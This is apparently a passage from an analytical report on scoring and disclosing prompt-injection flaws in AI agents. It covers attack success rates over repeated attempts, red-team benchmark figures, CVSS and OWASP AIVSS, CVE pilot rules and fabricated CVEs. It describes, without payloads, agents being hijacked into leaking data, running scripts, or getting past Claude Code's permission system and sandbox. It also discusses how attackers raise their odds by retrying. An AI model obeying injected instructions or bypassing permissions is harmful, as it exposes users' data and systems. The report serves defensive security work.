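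The number of reports could also discourage vendors from publishing CVE records. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. If Anthropic published a record for each, customers might struggle to tell which ones needed attention. This concern is a better reason to group related flaws than to omit them, and it hardly applies to a flaw the vendor itself considers Critical.

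Anthropic has given a more specific defence in a related case, a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox that Guan reported on April 3. It told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the flaw, and that it had published the corrected code on March 27 and shipped it four days later. This answers any claim that Anthropic ignored Guan's report, but it does little for customers, because attackers can easily study a change in public code that a busy administrator could easily miss.

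The Next Web blames the silence partly on the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. The CVE Program's existing rules already provide part of one, since a flaw rated 9.4 meets their test of significant harm almost by definition.

Anthropic follows a stricter timetable when it finds flaws in other organisations' software. Its disclosure policy aims to share details of High and Critical flaws with defenders after 30 days, or once a patch is available if that is sooner. The policy does not generally cover reports about Anthropic's own products. If the same timetable had applied to Guan's finding, users of Claude Code Security Review would have learned of it by the end of November 2025. They instead learned of it from Guan the following April.

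## Agent-hijacking tests: how to rate an attack that works only some of the time

GitHub first closed Guan's report about its Copilot agent partly because it could not reproduce the attack. Failure to reproduce an attack is a fair reason to doubt it in conventional software, where the same input usually gives the same result. But a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so an agent may follow an injected instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

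If an attack works 10% of the time, a vendor that tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time. A researcher can make a convincing video of an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 by trying until it works. Microsoft asked Tenable for a video of its Copilot Chat attack, but a video shows only that an attack can work, not how often.

### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

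The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers also report success within k attempts, which is the chance that at least one of k tries works. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the formula is:

```
Success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With a 10% chance per attempt, the chance of success within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

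An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If an injection works one time in a thousand and the attacker emails it to a thousand people whose agents all read it, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. This helps an attacker who will take anyone's data, but not one who wants a particular person's.

The difficulty and risk of another attempt vary between the cases. The attacker in Comment and Control could open another GitHub issue but risked a maintainer noticing. EchoLeak's attacker could send more emails but had to wait for the victim to ask Copilot a suitable question.

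Real attempts are often not independent. A filter that detects a hostile email will probably detect it again, and an instruction that doesn't fit the user's task may fail however often the attacker repeats it. In both cases, repeating the attack helps less than the formula predicts. But an attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than it predicts, at least until somebody notices the attempts.

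The formula can greatly overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed, as it did for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a test by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% within ten, which is fairly close, but 99% within 100. Some attacks evidently had little or no chance of succeeding however many times the attacker tried, so a single-attempt rate is not enough to calculate a long-run rate.

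### Where the success rate fits in CVSS

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works, but under version 3.1, analysts can account for unreliability in the Attack Complexity metric. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, describes an attack as high complexity if it needs multiple attempts, for example to win a race condition. For a remote attack that has full impact and needs no privileges or user interaction, a high-complexity rating lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.1.

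Version 4.0 rules this out, because its Attack Complexity ignores the number of attempts. An analyst could still choose High by arguing that the model's resistance to injection is a security measure, since its developer trained it to resist. But under FIRST's definition, an attacker who does nothing to overcome such a measure always fails, whereas a plain injection sometimes works against a trained model. It's also hard to tell whether a model ignored an instruction because of its security training or because it was working on the user's task.

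Attack Requirements fits better, because it covers attacks that "may succeed only occasionally" and the randomness in a model's output isn't there for security.

The objection is that Attack Requirements concerns *specific* conditions of deployment or execution. By FIRST's definition, the value is None if the attacker can expect the exploit to work "under all or most instances of the vulnerability". If "instances" means installations, an unreliable attack could still rate None, because every copy of the agent has the same randomness. A race condition is different because it requires two particular events to coincide.

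Present is still the more natural Attack Requirements value for an attack that usually fails. But the metric has only two values, so an attack that works 20% of the time gets the same reduction as one that works 0.1% of the time. The size of the reduction also depends on the rest of the vector. Choosing Present accounted for a full point of difference between the scores of two Claude Code flaws, but only a tenth of a point in the score for the automated version of TrustFall.

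There is a good case for leaving the success rate out of the base score. FIRST intends base metrics to describe qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments. A success rate can change whenever the vendor updates the model, and it depends on how many times the attacker tries. A vendor could argue for a lower score by counting only first attempts, and a researcher for a higher one by allowing 200. A success rate is also closer to likelihood, which the base score leaves out.

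The drawback is that an attack that fails 999 times in 1,000 can then have the same score as one that always works. A company that prioritizes fixes by score alone would treat the two as equally urgent. Publishing the measured success rate beside the vector string would avoid this, and nobody would have to decide which metric the rate belongs under.

### What repeated attempts showed in 2025

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early study of repeated attack attempts, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters hostile instructions while doing a legitimate task.

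CAISI chose five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an untrusted recipient an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each attack and 80% after 25. If the attempts had been independent and every task had the same chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%.

The average success rate hid large differences between the tasks. Running a malicious script worked often and could do serious damage. Mass data theft worked less often, but CAISI argued that developers should still take it seriously because the consequences would be much worse. This supports rating an attack's severity separately from its success rate.

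CAISI also found that results depended heavily on whether the attacks suited the model. In one simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack developed for the new model succeeded 81%. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks may therefore reflect the choice of attacks more than the agent's security.

With enough attempts, somebody will probably hijack any model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. If they had split their attempts evenly among the models, a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt would have given them about an 85% chance of hijacking a given model at least once. It is more useful to know that the models differed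 sharply in how hard they were to hijack, and that more capable models were not always harder.

### Measured rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, is detailed enough to show how much the test design matters. The table shows its results for Fable 5.1 with extended thinking on. Probes are an extra safeguard that checks what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. For the browser test, the last column shows results with auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block risky actions.

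| Setting | Attempts | Success without probes | Success with probes or auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use (clicking and typing on a screen) | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
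| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

A scenario counts as a success if at least one attempt works, so a defence can greatly reduce the share of successful attempts but barely reduce the number of successful scenarios. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters. But an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 scenarios, only two fewer than without the probes.

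The browser results again show that successes cluster. The 29 successes in 1,100 attempts fell in only 10 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread over about 26.

Anthropic calls the threat model for the coding and computer-use tests "deliberately permissive". Gray Swan's automated attacker had prepared on the same scenarios it was later tested on, which a real attacker usually cannot do, and it could try 200 times without anyone noticing. The 57% rate is therefore closer to a stress-test result than to an estimate of what users face. The browser attacks were less demanding in one respect, because testers had developed them against an older model and reused them. None succeeded in auto mode, which shows that the system resisted those attacks but is weaker evidence that it would resist attacks designed for it.

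An attack success rate reported for one model may also include another model's responses. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as potentially dangerous, for example because it seems to involve hacking, an older model may answer instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined rate is still the right one for judging the product, since users get the same substitution, but it is a poor measure of the newer model alone.

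In a separate benchmark, Gray Swan tested models with 1,804 stored attacks in 37 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had no defences specific to prompt injection, and Anthropic did not know what safeguards the other developers' models had.

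This benchmark and the tests in the table give opposite results about which setting is riskier. Most successes against Fable 5.1 in the benchmark involved computer use, where the rate was 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. In the table, coding is much riskier. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also looked safer in coding in February. VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 coding attempts, but a 78.6% chance of success within 200 attempts in computer use, or 57.1% with safeguards. Whether coding agents or computer-use agents appear safer may depend on the attacker used in the test.

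Rates from different editions of a benchmark are not comparable either. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and the newer results included answers from substitute models, so the higher figure doesn't show that Opus 5 became easier to hijack.

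*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers several newer models. It puts hostile instructions into long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor ran all models at medium effort, with k = 5, and published 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 points |
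| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 points |

Given the intervals, the difference near the top of the ranking between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be chance, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 could not. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and based its tests on attacks its own researchers had found, so it had the expertise and a commercial reason to make a hard test.

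Opus 5's rate is 10.0% in PromptArmor's test, 0% in Anthropic's browser test with auto mode, and 90.93% against the stronger coding attacker without probes. All three figures can be correct, but each is an average over a collection of attacks, so none of them is the probability that a particular attack like EchoLeak or SearchLeak will work. A researcher reporting one flaw has to measure separately how often that attack works.

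### What a credible report discloses

A reader should be able to find the following details in a report of a successful attack:

- The exact model and product version, the date of the test, and whether another model could have answered. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers can change between the demonstration and the vendor's attempt to reproduce it.
- The settings, including thinking, effort, permissions and any safeguards that were on or off. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for some earlier Claude results had in fact used thinking, so even specialists can get this wrong.
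- The number of trials, and whether they repeated one attack or used several. "k = 5" could mean that the attacker had five chances, or that the tester averaged five runs.
- The failures as well as the successes. Tenable disclosed that its injection failed on some attempts, which made its report more believable, though a count would have been better.
- The exact words of the user's request. LayerX's victim asked Claude to "take care of it", which gave the agent more freedom than a request to list the day's meetings.
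- Whether the test used a default installation, and every change if it did not. LayerX left out its permission settings, which became central to its dispute with Anthropic.

Researchers can disclose all of this without publishing the hostile text. A vendor may need the text to reproduce the attack, but customers mostly need to know whether their setup resembles the one tested.

A few trials are much better than one, but they leave a wide range of possible success rates. Three successes in ten independent runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate. Thirty successes in 100 runs narrow the range to between 21% and 40%. If an attack never works in 200 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

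Vendors, too, should disclose their trials when they say they cannot reproduce an attack. If an attack works 10% of the time, a vendor has to run it 29 times under the researcher's conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If it works 5% of the time, the vendor needs 59 runs.

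## Proposals to change how agent flaws are scored and recorded

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) concluded in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* that four existing scoring systems barely distinguish between different attacks on language models, and suggested that future systems include success rates. OWASP has since designed a score specifically for agents. The CVE Program is trying out rules under which an attack's realism affects whether it issues a record.

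### Do existing scores separate attacks on AI?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. Besides prompt injection, the types included jailbreaks, which make a model break its own rules, and attacks that extract or poison its training data. They rated each attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD averages five ratings out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact and includes business harms such as a damaged reputation.

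Rating every attack by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity rate them, averaged the answers and checked the models' reasoning. The checks were necessary because Llama, for example, rated User Interaction as Required for some jailbreaks on the grounds that the attacker interacts with the model. CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the attacker.

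The researchers tested this method on nine older CVE records that already had human judgements. The models' CVSS vectors matched the human ones in seven cases, but their SSVC answers matched completely in only one. Even the CVSS result is weak evidence, since the models could have seen the published vectors in training.

Many of the ratings for the 56 attacks were nearly uniform. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of them, and by the researchers' count 53 had a proof of concept. Under SSVC, 47 fell in the most urgent category, "Immediate". The 16 attacks that extract a model's data or infer what it was trained on received only two distinct CVSS vectors, which differ only in Attack Complexity.

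The uniform ratings don't prove Mansour Bahar and Wazan's conclusion that the existing scoring systems are inadequate. The ratings may be similar because nearly all attacks on an online model arrive over a network, and attacks chosen from research papers usually have a proof of concept. Averaging three raters' scores also tends to reduce variation. The researchers had no independent ranking of how dangerous the attacks were, so they could not show that the scores missed real differences.

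The final scores vary more than the individual metrics. The eight prompt injections have CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3. Some of the study's other scores are wrong. It lists one vector as both 7.5 and 7.1, and scores another at 7.2 when the published formula gives 5.8. The researchers also used the older form of CVSS that includes Scope, so they didn't test version 4.0.

A bigger limitation is that they scored general techniques, whereas CVSS is meant for flaws in particular products. A technique's impact depends on what the agent can reach. They rated indirect prompt injection 5.9, with a Low impact on confidentiality, but Microsoft scored EchoLeak, which used the same technique, 9.3 because Copilot could reach the victim's mail and files.

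### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP designed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for that reach. The project released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the damage from an ordinary flaw. In its example, a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

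The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities:

```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (Factor sum ÷ 10) × Threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + Uplift) × Mitigation factor
```

The factor sum adds up the ratings for ten characteristics of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. By default, analysts set the threat multiplier to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1.00. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

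OWASP does not allow CVSS 3.1 scores as a starting point for AIVSS, so EchoLeak's published scores cannot be used. OWASP's worked examples are hypothetical attacks with no CVE record, although Spektion, a security vendor, writes that AIVSS also depends on a published one.

CVE-2026-54316, the Claude Code flaw that let the agent's web tool contact any page on Hugging Face without asking permission, does qualify. GitHub scored it 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. The table gives two illustrative sets of ratings for it. Both are defensible under OWASP's definitions, but neither comes from OWASP or Anthropic.

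| Factor | What earns a full point | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting in production or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive tools and planning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from the environment drive decisions | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | High variance with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1.0 |
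| Opacity | Nobody can trace why the agent acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Identity | The agent can take on different roles as it runs | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | The agent can change its tools, or write and run code | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **4.0** | **8.5** |

With the default multipliers, the lower reading adds 4 × 0.40 × 0.97, or about 1.6 points, for a score of 7.6 (High). The higher reading adds 4 × 0.85 × 0.97, or about 3.3 points, for a score of 9.3 (Critical).

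Self-modification accounts for the largest difference. Claude Code writes and runs code, which earns a full point under OWASP's definition. But OWASP's worked examples give no points for some abilities that are irrelevant to the attack, and an agent doesn't need to modify itself to leak data through a web tool. The autonomy score is also debatable, because Claude Code asks before many actions but users can turn that off.

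OWASP sensibly tells analysts to ignore small differences within a severity band, but these two readings fall in different bands. An analyst who chose the lower reading and also judged the defences strong would score the flaw 5.1.

### Does AIVSS measure likelihood?

One objection to AIVSS is that it adds weight for what an agent can do without measuring how likely an attack is to succeed. Only the threat multiplier deals with likelihood directly, and it has little effect once a proof of concept exists. If attackers began exploiting the Claude Code flaw, the higher reading would rise from 9.3 to 9.4 and the lower one would stay at 7.6.

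OWASP defends the small gap by arguing that prompt injections are often written in plain language and that AI can quickly turn a published description into a working attack. This is a good reason to expect attempts, but it gives little indication of how many will succeed.

The non-determinism factor can give a less reliable attack a higher score, because an agent that obeys an injection half the time is less predictable than one that obeys it on every run. OWASP acknowledges that a flaw may trigger only under certain random conditions, but its formula has no term for a measured success rate.

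AIVSS also counts some abilities twice. OWASP tells analysts to base the CVSS 4.0 ratings for subsequent systems on everything the agent can reach through its tools. They then add points for broad tools, although the starting score already includes much of the harm those tools make possible.

The uplift makes it harder to tell flaws apart, which was Mansour Bahar and Wazan's complaint about the older systems. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall in all four severity bands. Under AIVSS, the same examples score from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. For an agent with a factor sum of 6.5, the lowest in those examples, the default multipliers raise any flaw with a CVSS score of at least 1.8 to High or Critical.

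The example with the largest uplift, from 2.1 to 7.1, also contains an error. In it, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals over a long conversation. OWASP rates User Interaction as Active because the attacker has to engage in a dialogue, which is the same mistake Llama made. If no other person takes part, the correct value is None, and the starting score would be higher.

AIVSS is more useful for deciding how to reduce a risk than for ranking flaws. When the uplift is large, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory rather than concentrating on a patch, which would have been good advice for Comment and Control. An organisation can follow this advice by reviewing the ten factors, without calculating a score.

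Spektion considers it a distinguishing feature that each organisation calculates the AI-specific part of the score itself. This makes sense for a company assessing its own deployment, since it knows which tools its agent has. But the result is a poor replacement for a vendor's published score, because two companies with different deployments could correctly score the same flaw differently.

### The case for keeping CVSS

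In *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bug bounty company Intigriti, Barlow (2026) argues that CVSS may be enough once the report names a concrete failure. The argument relies on separating AI security, which covers an AI system's data, capabilities and actions, from AI safety, which covers harmful, misleading or biased results. Such results may do no technical damage.

Barlow's security example is a shop's chatbot with a tool for looking up orders. If an injected instruction makes it return another customer's order, the attacker has gained unauthorised access to data, which CVSS can measure. If the attacker is remote, faces no obstacle and needs neither an account nor another person's help, the flaw scores 5.3 under version 3.1 when the loss of confidentiality is Low and 7.5 when it is High. The analyst doesn't need a separate factor for the chatbot's tools, because the exposed data already reflects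 what they can do.

Barlow's example of a safety flaw is a model that produces hateful language. This doesn't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability in the technical sense, and the harm depends on the audience. The same output would do far more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Intigriti therefore agrees a separate severity table with each customer, based on the outcomes that customer most wants to avoid. Intigriti sells this service, but the argument is sound because a bank and an entertainment company have different worst cases.

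OpenAI (2025) uses a similar technical test for its CVE records. Its policy covers flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy applies only to flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes.

The line between security and safety is less clear when the agent's judgement is the safeguard. In Thacker's example of an AI that reads security logs, the immediate failure is a misleading answer, but the result is a security breach. Scorers can record this in CVSS as a loss of integrity. A separate safety table would be a bad place for it, because the people responding to intrusions might never see it there.

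Nearly all the attacks in the earlier cases were security failures in Barlow's sense, since they exposed data or ran code. CVSS could describe the damage in each of them. But even when analysts agreed on the damage, their scores could differ because they disagreed about metrics such as User Interaction and Scope. Clearer guidance from FIRST on how those metrics apply to agents would address that disagreement more directly than a new formula.

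### The CVE Program's pilot for AI laboratories

AI has also become a major source of vulnerability reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast of 70,135 new CVE records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. The CVE Program created its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* because AI companies may find flaws faster than the existing process can handle. The pilot lets leading laboratories assign CVE numbers as researchers for an initial six months, after which the program will review the results.

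Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They may not assign a CVE number if the product's supplier is a CNA, so a laboratory that found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot would still depend on Microsoft to assign one. If the supplier is not a CNA, a participant can publish a record after 72 hours, provided nobody else has.

Under the pilot's most important rule for judging realism, the laboratory must not assign a number to a flaw that attackers can reach only in an installation that is "unsupported or lacks meaningful real-world security relevance", even if that installation is technically possible. The program suggests asking a language model whether the vulnerable environment is "guaranteed or even likely".

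This departs from CVSS, which does not account for how many customers use a configuration, and from the CVE Program's general advice to assign a CVE number when in doubt. The pilot supplements the general rules, but it gives laboratories a new reason to refuse to assign a number.

A strict reviewer and a lenient one could both follow the rule and still disagree about how the word "meaningful" applies to LayerX's attack on Claude Desktop, because the program sets no threshold. The installation was supported, since Anthropic offered both extensions and desktop connectors as ordinary features. The attack's relevance is harder to judge, because LayerX did not say how many users had the necessary tools and permissions. Even a rare configuration can be important if the few companies that use it hold valuable secrets.

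The program also recommends that laboratories record the conditions an attack needs, including configurations, authentication and dependencies. This modest change would have helped in several earlier cases. Microsoft's one-sentence description of EchoLeak did not mention that the victim had to ask Copilot a question, and Google's record for Gemini CLI omitted the risk from text injected into issues. If records listed these conditions, readers could check the score against them and decide whether their own setup is exposed.

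Under the pilot, participants should also obtain a record for every qualifying flaw they disclose, whatever its severity. But the pilot mainly sets rules for laboratories when they find flaws. It does not change who decides on an outsider's report about a laboratory's own agent, so Comment and Control could still have gone without a record.

Two more organisations can now assign CVE numbers. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. GitHub issued the records for the Claude Code flaws described earlier, but Anthropic can now issue such records itself if its authority covers its own products. The CSAI Foundation, which works on the security of AI agents, has announced that it has also been authorised as a CNA. An independent body could be useful when a vendor declines to issue a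 record, although the vendor normally gets the first opportunity.

### Fewer second opinions from NIST

The same growth in reports led NIST to end routine second scoring. NIST says submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said of the database that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

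The Hacker News (2026) lists priority criteria under which an agent used in federal agencies could still qualify for NIST's other additions, such as lists of affected products, but not for a routine second score.

NIST also moved its backlog of records published before March 1, 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. It now reanalyses a record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its work. This matters for agent flaws because researchers often publish the useful details after the vendor's brief advisory. A researcher whose report contradicts the vendor's score is better off emailing NIST, because adding a link to the record may not prompt a reanalysis.

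Losing NIST's separate scores matters, but the loss is easy to exaggerate because NIST's analysts often worked from the vendor's own short description. One vendor score published with its conditions and reasons would be more informative than two scores based on the same sentence.

### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In July 2026, a new GitHub repository published dozens of advisories with CVE numbers, many of them for SQLite, a widely used database engine. Afek Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, investigated and reports in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026) that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but its CVE record contained unverified details.

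JFrog examined six of the SQLite records closely. Their scores ranged from 7.5 to 9.8, and Red Hat had initially scored one of them 10.0. JFrog compared each advisory with SQLite's source code, then ran the supplied demonstrations on official versions with a tool that detects memory errors. None triggered the claimed flaw. Some advisories cited functions that did not exist in the affected version, and one referred to lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines.

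Berger also ran the advisories through an AI text detector, which labelled them as machine-written. That is much weaker evidence than the source code. It also matters less, because whether a person or an AI wrote an advisory doesn't settle whether the flaw it describes is real.

An analyst who rates what an advisory describes can produce a correct CVSS vector for a flaw that does not exist, and Berger says no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce the bug. The scores had looked well supported because, according to Berger, both the NVD and CISA rated the flaws as critical. Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE, which assigns many CVE numbers, seems to accept reports from anybody without validation but demands validation to remove a CVE.

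*Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) says that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. The pilot's requirements for reproducible evidence and human validation would have stopped these reports, but they apply only to participating laboratories, and an anonymous person using MITRE's public form faces a lower standard.

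A false report about an agent could be much harder to disprove. SQLite's code is public, and the same query normally gives the same result, so JFrog could check specific claims. An outsider usually cannot inspect an assistant that runs on a vendor's servers, and a few failed attempts to reproduce the attack prove little. The best evidence of a flaw in a hosted agent is therefore confirmation by the vendor or reproduction by an independent researcher.
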